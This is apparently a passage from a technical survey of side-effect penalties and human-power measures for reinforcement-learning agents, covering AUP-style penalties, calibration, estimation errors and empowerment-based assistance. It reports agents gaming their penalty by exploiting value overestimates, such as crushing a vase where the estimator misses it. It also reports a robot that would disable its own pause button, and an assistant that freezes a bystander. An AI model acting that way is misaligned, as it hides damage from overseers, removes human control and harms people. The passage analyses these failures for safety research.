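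Even a strong correlation between the values of different goals would not be enough. The penalty compares the state after an action with the state after doing nothing, so the changes in value that the agent's actions cause have to be correlated. Suppose a household robot might later have to make tea or show someone a photo album. Each goal has a value of 0.9 when the battery is charged and 0.1 when it is nearly flat, except that the album goal has a value of 0 once the album has burned. If the battery is charged half the time and the album has burned in 1% of states, the correlation between the two values is 0.99. But burning the album does not change the value of the tea goal, so a penalty built on that goal, or on any number of goals that don't involve the album, would not penalize burning it.

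The random rewards in the gridworlds would take different values in two states that differ only in whether the album has burned. Five of these rewards were enough there, but that is weaker support for the SafeLife method than it seems, because a network can't learn rewards that are sensitive to every detail of the state in a large environment. A learnable reward depends on a few prominent features, and an album that fills one cell of a 25 by 25 view is unlikely to be among them.

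Per-state random rewards would also produce weaker penalties in a large environment, even with perfect values. If a patient agent can reach any of N states and stay there, its best reward averages N/(N + 1), and losing half of the states lowers that average by about 1/N. The loss is 0.05 with 18 states and 0.001 with 1,000 states.

Turner and his co-authors suggest that the same correlation may explain how a UVFA can generalize across goals. If the goals' values rise and fall together, a network that has learned some of them has already learned most of what it needs for the others. But unless its training includes goals that need the album, the network also has no basis for predicting a loss when the album burns. It may still have one advantage, because it can exploit regularities other than correlations. The values of "vase whole" and "cup whole" may be unrelated, yet a UVFA could learn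 that broken things stay broken and apply the rule to both. A penalty with a fixed value for one goal can't do that.

### Scores instead of values

Some later penalties still compare an action with doing nothing, as AUP does, but change where the values come from. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses Q-values learned in situations the agent imagines. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) drops long-run values and averages the changes in simple auxiliary utilities, such as whether the off-switch still works.

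*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows the widest range of scoring functions. Its penalty Δ(s, a), like AUP's, sums the absolute differences between the scores of action a and those of a safe default action, but each score can come from any function that outputs a number, such as a Q-value, a hand-written rule or another model's rating. The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action and λ is the weight on the penalty.

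This removes the need to learn optimal values, but it also changes what the penalty measures. A Q-value for "vase whole" drops as soon as the vase is certain to break, because it accounts for later outcomes, whereas a rating of the current action drops at that point only if the rater foresees the break.

The second change is that the program sets λ from results. This matters because fixed weights are fragile. On SafeLife, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) reports a strong dependence on the weight, and its agents with few side effects often did very little. The calibrated method observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 after each step and updates

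$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where α is the target rate of loss and η is a step size. The weight rises after harm and drifts down otherwise. If doing nothing never causes a loss and every other action has a positive penalty, the average loss over steps 0 to t is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1},$$

where λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. With λ̄ = 5, a starting weight of 0 and η = 0.1, the excess over the target is at most 0.05 after 1,000 steps.

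The paper compares the method with a fixed-weight AUP penalty in a 10 by 12 gridworld where the number of animals to avoid rises in summer and falls in winter. Both agents used exact auxiliary Q-values. In a 70-step summer run, the fixed-weight agent harmed 88 animals and the calibrated agent harmed 61. In winter, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and harmed 19 animals, while the calibrated agent visited nearly twice as many squares and harmed 55. The calibrated agent's target allowed this extra harm. A target of 0.01 would still permit one broken vase every hundred steps, and the paper says the method suits rare catastrophes poorly.

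Calibration also can't make up for scores that miss the damage. Let B be the most the agent can gain, by its own score, from departing from the default, and let κ be the smallest penalty on any harmful action. A weight of B/κ then prevents all harm. If the scores' errors add up to at most σ, the weight has to rise to B/(κ − 2σ). With B = 1 and κ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 raises the weight from 2 to 3.3, and at σ = 0.25 no weight guarantees that all harm is prevented.

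If burning the album changes none of the scores, κ is zero and no weight λ is high enough to deter the robot. Each reported loss then raises λ, which increases the penalty on every harmless action that disturbs some score but leaves burning the album unpenalized. If the robot gains anything by burning it, a higher λ makes the robot more likely to do so.

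## Estimation errors and an agent that optimises against them

The robot in the last example burns the album because none of its scores covers the album. A shared model that covers every goal avoids that problem, but its values are still estimates. Errors in those estimates produce side-effect penalties for damage that never happened, and an agent can learn to seek out states where the errors hide real damage.

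### A penalty for nothing

Suppose an action leaves a goal exactly as achievable as before, so the true values in the actual state s and the baseline state b are equal. The estimated values will still differ a little. If the error e in the difference is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a losses-only penalty keeps the positive errors and sets the others to zero. A penalty on all changes counts every error as positive. On average the two come to

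$$\mathbb{E}[\max(e,0)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma,\qquad \mathbb{E}|e|=\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

The errors average zero, and the bias comes from the function f. Any function with a bend or a curve, including squaring, introduces this bias.

The error from sampling too few goals cancels over many training steps, but this bias is present in every goal, so sampling more goals doesn't remove it. With σ = 0.1, the losses-only penalty for a harmless action averages 0.04 with either ten goals or 1,000, and only the spread shrinks, from 0.02 to 0.002. A σ of 0.1 is a reasonable assumption. The 56-number embeddings for ten breakable objects had a typical error of about 0.07 per value, and the difference between two values with independent errors of that size has a σ of 0.1.

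Suppose an action makes 2% of the goals impossible, and each of those goals had a value of 0.8. The correct penalty is 0.016. The estimated penalty is about 0.055, compared with an estimate of 0.04 for an action that does no damage. Doing nothing still gets a penalty of exactly zero under a stepwise baseline, because both values then come from the same state.

Estimation noise can make an agent less careful. Suppose a shortcut takes 18 steps and ruins 2% of goals, while a detour takes 20 steps and ruins none. Ignoring small real changes in distance, if the noise adds 0.04 to the penalty per step, the shortcut's total penalty is about 0.74 and the detour's is 0.80. The shortcut also earns its reward sooner. No value of the penalty weight β would make this agent take the detour, because the noise adds 0.08 for the two extra steps, while the damage adds only 0.02.

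Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in environments where small actions have large, chaotic consequences. Every action leads to a state very different from the baseline, so the agent either does nothing or, with a lower penalty coefficient, acts under a penalty that doesn't distinguish harmful changes from chaotic ones. Estimation noise produces this effect even when the environment isn't chaotic.

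The bias nearly disappears for goals where the action causes a large loss. With σ = 0.1, a real loss of 0.1 is estimated as 0.108 on average, and a real loss of 0.2 as 0.201. Almost all of the false penalty therefore comes from goals that the action doesn't affect, which are usually the great majority.

### When the errors cancel

Only the error in the difference matters, so an error that both values share does no harm. If a network rates a goal 0.1 too high in both s and b, the subtraction removes the mistake. If each value has an error with standard deviation τ, and the two errors have correlation c, then

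$$\sigma=\tau\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

With τ = 0.1, independent errors give a σ of 0.14 and a false losses-only penalty of 0.056. At a correlation of 0.9, σ falls to 0.045 and the false penalty to 0.018. At 0.99, they fall to 0.014 and 0.006. Only the 0.006 penalty is clearly smaller than the 0.016 penalty for ruining 2% of the goals.

Using the same network, goals and task vectors for the current state and the baseline state should give similar errors when the two states are close. If the baseline is inaction since the start of the episode, the errors are likely to become less similar over time, because the states drift apart. Damage can also make the errors differ, since a room with a broken vase may be unlike anything in the training data while the baseline state is well represented there.

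Averaging over goals does not remove errors that many of them share. If every goal's value is 0.05 too low in one particular state, entering that state always adds 0.05 to the penalty. Leaving it incurs no penalty, even if the agent breaks something on the way out, as long as the damage lowers no goal's value by more than 0.05.

### Damaged states have the least data

The simplest model of these errors is a table of values averaged from independent recorded runs. In *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard error of the value of action a in state s is

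$$\frac{\sigma_z}{\sqrt{N_s\,\beta(a\mid s)}},$$

where σ_z is the standard deviation of the return, N_s is the number of visits to s, and β(a | s) is here the share of those visits in which the recorded policy chose a. Take a σ_z of 0.5 and an action chosen 5% of the time. In a state with 10,000 visits, the standard error is about 0.02. In a state with a broken vase and 20 visits, it is 0.5, which makes the estimate useless.

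The direction of the error depends on the estimator. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues approximated reachability from the states and transitions the agent had encountered. Their update could only raise a value, as the agent discovered new routes. An unfamiliar state has few known routes out of it, so its values start too low and the penalty for entering it is too high, making the agent overly cautious. A neural network instead generalises from similar inputs, so it can give a room with a broken vase nearly the same values as a room with an intact one and make the penalty too low.

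Networks also tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, because the training target uses whichever action the current estimates rate highest, even if it was never recorded. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, trained forward-backward networks on maze recordings of different sizes and qualities. As the data got smaller and poorer, the predicted values rose, while the actual returns of all the policies stayed low. In another test, they deleted every leftward move from the recordings. The remaining data held enough information to reach two goals, but after a million training steps the standard networks could reach neither.

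Errors can also occur when no data is missing. Zheng and colleagues computed the training loss analytically in their three-state test, so no state was short of data, but they still found errors.

### An agent that looks for overestimates

Q-learning is also known to overestimate values. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to the maximum over actions in the training target. If five actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 0.1, the highest estimate is on average 0.12 too high, and the update passes that excess back to earlier states. The usual fix is to train two value networks and move both toward the lower of their two predictions. This overestimation arises during learning, regardless of how the agent later uses the values. If it inflates all states about equally, the subtraction in a penalty removes most of it.

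An agent can also exploit estimation errors that have no average bias. Suppose the estimated average value over goals has an error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 across states. An agent rewarded for increasing this average, with 100 otherwise equal states in reach, will settle in the state with the largest overestimate. That overestimate will typically be about 0.125, eight times the true drop in average value from ruining 2% of the goals. Taking the lower of two networks' values helps less than it seems to, because the agent then seeks states that both networks overestimate, and networks trained on the same data tend to make errors in the same states.

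How much the agent can gain from overestimates depends on the form of the penalty. The future-task bonus without a reference agent rewards any overestimate. With the reference agent, the baseline's value caps the bonus for each goal. A losses-only penalty can't fall below zero, so an overestimate can reduce it only by the size of the real loss it hides, but hiding that loss defeats the penalty's purpose. If the penalty counts all changes, any amount by which an overestimate exceeds the real loss is also penalised, so the agent gains most from errors that match the damage.

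Suppose a robot has two ways to get a vase out of its path. It can knock the vase over, which happened often in training, so the network correctly gives the goal "vase whole" a value near zero afterward. Or it can crush the vase behind a door, which never happened in training, and the network's value estimates barely change. Crushing the vase gets a smaller penalty, so the robot will learn to do that through trial and error.

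Whether the mistake gets corrected depends on whether the estimator keeps learning. In the 2020 gridworld experiments, the value network learned alongside the agent, so repeated visits to an overrated state would eventually lower its estimated value. In SafeLife, the auxiliary value network stayed fixed while the agent trained against it. Learning only from recorded data has the same weakness. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that optimizing toward poorly supported actions may exploit extrapolation errors that new interaction can't correct.

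### What recent models get wrong

The large zero-shot models have the same trouble when a new task takes them outside their data. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that moves around a ring, with most of the recorded states near the inner edge. They used a forward-backward model to encode rewards in the shape of a square, two circles or a cross. The standard encoding blurred all three into smooth blobs, because it fits the reward where data are dense, even if the important part lies elsewhere. They stress that the networks could represent the shapes, and that the failure came from the step that turns a reward into a task vector. For a penalty, this is a practical consequence of the data distribution acting as a prior over goals.

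The size of the effect is clearest in Tu and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid, where least squares reconstructs the few high-reward states poorly. They gave one pretrained model 50 target poses. The model succeeded 14.4% of the time with task vectors obtained by least squares from a reward for being close to the pose, and 50.0% of the time with the backward network's output for the pose. The networks and policies were the same in both cases. A penalty over single-state goals should therefore use the backward network's output for each goal state.

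Their theory also shows why success rates can hide errors in values. For a true reward r and an encoded reward r̂, the value an agent loses by following the best policy for r̂ is at most

$$\lVert\Delta M\rVert_1\,\lVert\Delta r\rVert_\infty,$$

where Δr is the error in the reward and ΔM is the difference between the two policies' successor measures. The loss is zero if both policies spend their time in the same states, however wrong the encoded reward is, but a penalty still gets the full error in the reward.

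A quasimetric method can treat a lucky teleport as a reliable shortcut. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error a *path mirage*. The inflated value estimates spread back to earlier states, so the agent keeps heading for the teleporter even when it can't reach the goal from one of the exits.

The standard training loss for these methods explains part of this. It gives outcomes that are better than predicted a weight of κ and worse ones a smaller weight of 1 − κ. Suppose a robot tosses a vase onto a sofa and the vase survives one time in three, so the true value of "vase whole" just before it lands is 0.33. With κ at 0.9, the estimate settles at 0.82. The estimated damage from the toss is then 0.18 when it should be 0.67.

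Value estimates also go wrong when the environment stops behaving as it did in training. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make a humanoid robot copy recorded motions, without varying the wind or gravity. Its error in joint positions was 117.2 under familiar conditions and 194.7 under unfamiliar wind and gravity. Training across many conditions reduced the error under unfamiliar conditions to 151.6 but raised it under familiar ones to 132.7, because a policy that can't tell which conditions it is in averages over them. Adding a network that infers the conditions from recent experience reduced the errors to 145.9 under unfamiliar conditions and 121.5 under familiar ones.

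Side effects can be changes of this kind. If a robot jams an elevator and the state description doesn't include the elevator's condition, the estimator still assigns high values to goals upstairs. Inferring the condition from experience would help only after the robot or someone else had tried the elevator.

### Pessimistic estimates and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to lower the values wherever data are scarce. Jeen and his co-authors add a term to the forward-backward loss that lowers the values of actions outside the recordings and raises those of recorded ones. With this term, the networks reached both goals in the maze without leftward moves. It improved performance on poor datasets without reducing it on good ones, but a fixed strength for the term worked unreliably, so they had to adjust it during training.

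The penalty subtracts an action's value from the value of doing nothing. Lowering the value of an untried action therefore makes the penalty larger, which is cautious, but lowering the value of doing nothing makes it smaller. Recordings of a busy robot may contain very few idle steps, so this training could weaken the penalty for every action at once. To avoid this, the recordings would need plenty of idle steps. The method also lowers the values of unrecorded actions in recorded states but doesn't address states that are missing from the recordings.

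An ensemble of networks can make an agent avoid unfamiliar states, where value estimates are less accurate. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the lowest value that any of several networks gives to a state and goal. With five networks and independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest value is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low. If the standard deviation is 0.02 in a familiar baseline state and 0.2 in an unfamiliar one, an unaffected goal appears to lose about 0.21 on average. The agent will therefore also avoid harmless unfamiliar states, such as a room that someone has just repainted. Each value requires running five networks. Averaging their values instead would reduce the noise and the false penalty, but it would not reduce errors that the networks share.

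Disagreement between networks is also a rough guide to the uncertainty of their predictions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses linear models fitted exactly to a fixed dataset. The spread of the ensemble's predictions depends on the scale α of the random starting weights, while the correct variance depends on τ, the spread of plausible weights before seeing any data. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and halving α would cut it to a quarter with no new data. In this linear case, the spread still ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, so an ensemble could identify unfamiliar states even if it can't set the size of the penalty for entering them.

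### Reweighting toward supported regions

Asadulaev and his co-authors keep the trained networks but change how they choose the task vector. The forward-backward networks already contain an estimate of how often a policy visits each state relative to the recorded data. The method uses this ratio to reweight the recorded rewards, counting states without data as zero, then searches for the vector with the highest estimated return. On 16 standard control tasks, this raised the average score from 592.5 to 627.2. It worked better with fewer search steps. The researchers suggest that longer searches over-optimize an imperfect objective, which is the same failure as when an agent exploits overestimates.

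The gain didn't carry over when Tu and colleagues ran the method on nine OGBench domains, where it averaged 40.2% success against 40.8% for plain least squares. Results varied widely by domain. Success rose from 7.6% to 33.5% on a tabletop scene but fell from 51.5% to 37.9% in one of the mazes. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that if a task needs long stretches outside the data, their correction can only trade performance against caution. For a penalty, setting unsupported states to zero is the wrong kind of caution because it gives goals there no weight, as the data-based priors did.

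Reweighting the goals has a similar flaw. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) trains a classifier to recognize goals that look reachable, then samples those more often than random ones. This should help an agent that has to reach goals, but, like hindsight relabelling, it would train less on the impossible pairs that a penalty depends on. The classifier also relies on the value network's output, so an impossible goal that the network overrates may be sampled more often, as if it were reachable.

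### A dead zone

Small differences are mostly noise, so the penalty can use f(d) = max(d − δ, 0), which is zero for any loss below a threshold δ. The table shows the effect when σ = 0.1 and an action makes 2% of the goals, each with a value of 0.8, impossible.

| Threshold δ | Average penalty from noise | Penalty from the real damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.012 |
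| 0.3 | 0.00004 | 0.010 |

At a threshold of twice σ, the real damage counts 14 times as much as the noise. Thresholding takes almost no computation and seems to be the best remedy to try first for random errors.

A dead zone ignores any loss below δ, so with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.2 the agent can make a goal more than 160 steps away unreachable without penalty, because the goal's value is already below 0.2. Under a stepwise baseline, the agent can also avoid the penalty by doing damage gradually, since twenty steps that each lower a goal's value by 0.03 add up to a loss of 0.6 without any step reaching the threshold. A baseline of inaction since the start would catch the total, but its errors cancel less well. A dead zone also doesn't help with systematic errors. If the network overestimates the value after a vase breaks, so that the loss appears to be only 0.05, the agent gets no penalty.

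Kang and colleagues instead apply a threshold during training. Their loss penalizes the network when its value for a random goal changes by more than a set amount between consecutive states. This smooths out local fluctuations, which would make the value errors at s and b more alike. But when a vase breaks, the value of the goal "vase whole" should fall sharply in a single step, so the same term would train the network to understate the damage.

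### Breaking things in a simulator

These remedies all work around a lack of data about damage. The alternative is to collect that data in simulation, where breaking things does no harm. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating their mean with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 samples of each action in each state. A table covering ten breakable objects, 100 squares and five actions would need about 51 million simulated steps, roughly a quarter of what P-BFM's humanoid controller used. With 20 objects it would need 52 billion, so the network would have to generalize from one broken object to another.

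The simulated agent also has to reach the damaged states. Grigsby and colleagues report that behavioral foundation models struggle to gather their own data because their policies settle into a narrow range of behavior. To counter this, they add a second value estimate, with an adjustable weight, based on rewards for reaching new states within an episode and for outcomes the agent predicted badly. With a high weight, the agent would presumably reach many states with broken vases. Starting some episodes with objects already broken is simpler and guarantees that the data include damaged states.

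The designer then has to decide what can break and how. Side-effect penalties were supposed to spare the designer from listing every kind of damage by hand. A physics simulator reduces this work because the designer has to specify only how objects break, not which ones people care about, but it will still miss the scratched floor or the frightened cat. A real home will also differ from the simulated one, so the estimator will be subject to the same kind of shift that raised the humanoid's error from 117.2 to 194.7.

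## Estimating what other agents could achieve

A simulator can teach a robot what it could still do after breaking something, but the people who share its rooms may lose more than the robot does. A penalty that protects them needs V_{h,g}(s), the discounted chance that person h reaches goal g from state s if that is what they want. The general penalty then sums over people as well as goals:

$$\sum_h\sum_g P(g)\,f\big(V_{h,g}(b)-V_{h,g}(s)\big).$$

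Suppose a robot leaves a heavy crate in a kitchen doorway, two steps from where everyone is standing. With γ at 0.9, the goal "be in the kitchen" has a value of 0.81 while the doorway is clear. The robot can shove the crate aside in one extra step, so its own value drops to 0.73. For a person who can't move the crate, the value drops to 0. The person's value is 0.59 if the robot would clear the doorway on request, which takes three extra steps, and the person knows they can ask.

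The value a person can achieve depends on their abilities, behavior and beliefs, and on what the robot does later. An estimator needs a policy for every goal that each person might have. The robot can't learn those policies by practice because it can't act with the person's body. Recordings of the person cover only the goals they have already pursued.

### Value functions supplied in advance

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume this problem away by giving their agent the value functions V and their probabilities P(V). When the agent finishes its task in state s′, its reward for the last step is

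$$\alpha_1 r+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count.

They tested this in the workshop gridworld with the single key, this time with agents that take turns. The learner makes a box and leaves, and then a newcomer arrives to make another. As when the two agents worked side by side, a small α₂ is enough to make the learner return the key. With larger values, it leaves the key near the newcomer's entrance and carries extra wood and a hammer to the factory, even though it loses 12 points by leaving the wood. The two agents' combined reward peaks at a middle value of α₂. Beyond that, the learner takes on work that the newcomer could have done with the same or a smaller loss of reward.

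The weights can also differ between people. In another example, three agents head for an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. A learner that gives the owner no weight crosses the garden, and one that gives the owner a weight of 1 goes around. At a weight of 10, the learner gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too.

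An agent that receives the bonus only at the end has a reason never to finish if the bonus would be negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and her co-authors prove that the best policy still finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is always possible.

In the turn-taking experiment, the set held one value function, for one newcomer with one known task in a small grid. A household robot would need a value function for each guess about each person's task, and each function would have to be accurate even in states where something has gone wrong. The paper leaves open how to obtain a realistic distribution of value functions or compute with one. It suggests obtaining one through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warns that a robot with the wrong functions may seem to protect people when it doesn't. Reward scale is another problem, because a person whose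 rewards happen to be ten times larger than everyone else's counts ten times as much.

### A model of fallible people

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) derive the value functions from a model of how people pursue goals. A goal is a set of states, such as every state in which the person is in the kitchen. Its value is the probability that the person reaches one of those states, so it runs from 0 to 1 for everyone.

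The people in the model make mistakes. With some probability they act out of habit. Otherwise they pick each action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is what they think the action is worth for their goal. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the action they think is best.

The robot then measures each person's power by summing over goals:

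$$X_h(s)=\sum_g V_{h,g}(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \text{power}=\log_2 X_h(s)\ \text{bits}.$$

Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits. The exponent ζ is 2 in the experiment, and a value above 1 gives more weight to reliable options. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give a sum of 2, while four goals with even odds give 4 × 0.5² = 1.

The number of options a robot should offer can depend heavily on the β it assumes. Suppose the robot offers k buttons, each of which leads to a different goal. The chance of pressing the right one is e^β/(e^β + k − 1), and with ζ = 2 the sum is largest when k is about e^β − 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest a β between 3 and 7 for people who err in 5% to 0.1% of their choices. A person with a β of 3 does best with about 19 buttons, which give a sum of 5.3. If the robot assumed a β of 5, it would offer 147 buttons, and this person's sum would fall to 2.2.

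### Learning in two phases

In the first phase, the robot learns Q-values and a policy for each person and each goal. The Q-values are calculated as if each person expects the robot to take whichever action hurts the goal most, among those it hasn't ruled out. This gives the robot a reason to make binding promises. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B done. If the robot labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, the sum over the two goals can approach 2. If it does A without asking, the sum is 1. If it plans to respond to the buttons but leaves them unlabelled, the person can only guess, and the sum is 0.5.

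The second phase keeps the people's policies fixed and learns what they would achieve alongside the robot as it really behaves. The program draws a goal for each person, simulates some steps, and moves V_{h,g}(s) toward the usual one-step target, with no maximum over actions. It moves the estimate of X_h(s) toward the number of goals times V_{h,g}(s)² for the sampled goal. At the same time it trains the robot's own policy on the reward

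$$-\Big(\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h(s)}\Big)^{1.1}.$$

This is a bonus for people's options, so it has no baseline, and the robot is rewarded for creating new options as well as preserving old ones.

Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge but are less sure of the second, because the robot's policy changes what people can achieve, which changes the robot's reward and so its policy. Even the model of a single person can have several solutions. In their example, someone can stay in a good state or leave it forever. If they are likely to leave by mistake later, staying now is worth little, so they have little reason to be careful. At a β of about 0.275, the equations allow a 52%, 59% or 72% chance of staying. A learner could settle on any of these, and each implies a different value for the same person.

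The scheme as described learns separately for each person and goal. For large numbers of both, Heitzig and Potham propose single networks that take descriptions of the person and the goal as extra inputs. Such a network is a UVFA with the person as an added input, and it could in principle generalize to a visitor who was not in the training data, using facts such as height and strength. It would also have to generalize over combinations of state, goal and person, most of which would never appear in training. An exact sum for ten people with 1,000 goals each takes 10,000 evaluations per state, so the robot would have to sample here too.

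They have tested only the tabular version. In their gridworld, a locked door that the person can't open blocks access to part of the map, and every open cell is a possible goal. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it got no reward for these steps. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behavior when the values are close to exact. But five successes in five runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, and the experiment had only one person and one map and didn't compare the method with any other.

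### Why squaring inflates the estimate

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the measure from axioms. For example, if a goal has the same value in two states, that value must not affect how the states compare, so the measure must be a function of a sum over goals. Adding a goal that the person can't reach must not change the measure, so such a goal must contribute zero. The measure must also favor reliability, and discounting all goals equally must never change a ranking. These two requirements leave only powers of each goal's value with an exponent above 1. Finally, power in two unrelated situations must add up, so the measure is the logarithm of the sum.

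Estimated values break the axiom about unreachable goals. When a goal's true value is 0, any error in its estimate, positive or negative, adds a positive amount once squared. With a typical error of 0.05, each unreachable goal adds 0.0025 on average, so 1,000 of them add 2.5. A person gets only 2 from two goals they are certain to achieve.

Suppose a person is certain to be able to achieve two goals, and the robot's action makes one of them impossible. The true sum falls from 2 to 1, a loss of one bit, but the estimated sum falls from 4.5 to 3.5, a loss of only 0.36 bits. As with the losses-only penalty, sampling more goals doesn't help.

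Unlike in that penalty, noise here makes bad states look good. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 in an unfamiliar state where the person can reach only one goal. The 1,000 unreachable goals then add 10, so the estimated sum is 11. The robot would prefer this state to a familiar one with a sum of 4.5, where the person can certainly reach two goals. It would therefore have an incentive to lead people into unfamiliar states.

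One remedy is to train two networks and multiply their estimates instead of squaring a single estimate. If the networks' errors are independent and average zero, the products for the 1,000 unreachable goals also average zero, and together they add noise of about 0.08. Errors that the networks share would remain. A higher exponent also suppresses small errors. With ζ = 4 and normally distributed errors, the same goals add about 0.02, but a goal with a 50% chance of being reached then counts only a sixteenth as much as a certain one.

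The 2026 paper also suggests a way to avoid listing goals. If every state is a goal and no two routes lead to the same state, then

$$X_h(s)=1+\gamma^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}\Pr(s')^{\zeta}\,X_h(s'),$$

where Pr(s′) is the chance that the person gets to s′ next if they try. The program then needs only one number per person and state. When several routes do lead to the same state, the formula counts each route as a goal of its own. For someone with four possible moves in an empty room and a γ of 0.99, each extra step of the time horizon multiplies the sum by almost four, so the measure would mostly count ways of wandering around.

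Errors in these sums can also affect whether people can stop the robot. In one of the 2026 examples, the robot can disable its own pause button. Let y be the person's sum with the robot's help, x the sum without it, and p the chance per step that the person presses the button. If x and y are both large, the robot leaves the button working only when p·γ·(y − x) is below about 1. At p = 5%, the robot disables the button once it estimates that its help adds more than about 20 to the sum, so overestimating how much it helps could lead it to disable the button.

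Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper on estimating the measure at scale. As of December 2026, it doesn't seem to have appeared.

### Influence instead of goals

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that needs no list of goals. It acts to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions influence what happens later. Contrastive networks suit this because they learn a ratio whose average logarithm is the information, in bits, that an action carries about the future. The method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

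*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to writing assistants. It uses a pre-trained language model in place of the person to estimate how predictable the person's next piece of text is, and trains the assistant to write the parts where the person's own choice would have made little difference.

An estimate of this kind measures a person's influence through the actions they usually take. If they choose evenly between two rooms, their choice carries 1 bit of information. If they go to the kitchen 99% of the time, it carries only 0.08 bits, so locking the other room barely lowers the estimate, even though they may later need that room badly.

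A person can have a lot of influence over their environment and still be unable to reach their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals, seven useless switches and three time steps. If the robot keeps the switches working and blocks the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If it blocks the switches and opens the way to the goals, the person can reach any goal, but there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore keep the switches working and block the goals.

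Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, had to guard against the same problem when they estimated an agent's own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Their agent learned to build houses and use tools, but they counted only its influence over its inventory, so that it wouldn't seek control over variables such as its own hunger. Choosing which variables count is a milder form of choosing goals. Their estimate also comes from skills that the agent practises itself, and a robot can't practise a person's skills for them.

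Power and empowerment can rank states differently even when every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drew 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with power. The rank correlation averaged only 0.58. They also propose a way to check whether people's choices still matter without needing a policy for each goal. The check compares how often people reach the goal they were pursuing with how often the outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random. Figures of 90% and 15%, for example, would show that their choices still matter. The check needs a record of what people were trying to do, and it doesn't cover goals they have never tried.

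### Bystanders

All these estimates cover only the people the designer includes. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one user in 5 by 5 gridworlds that also contained a bystander. They used simulation to estimate the bystander's empowerment three steps ahead, and compared it with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

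| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers and serves the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition includes any drop, however small. An assistant with no real effect on the bystander could therefore show a drop in about half the layouts through estimation noise, so the rates near 50% are weak evidence of harm. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence. Yang and her co-authors think the assistant with that rate froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do so, because its estimate assumed that the bystander moves at random.

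Other harm came from neglect. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goals never appeared, so the assistant left it there.

When the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had lowered it, and didn't change significantly in the rest. The user's reward fell. For this to work, the assistant must know what actions each bystander can take, and a large gain for the user can still outweigh a bystander's loss in the sum.

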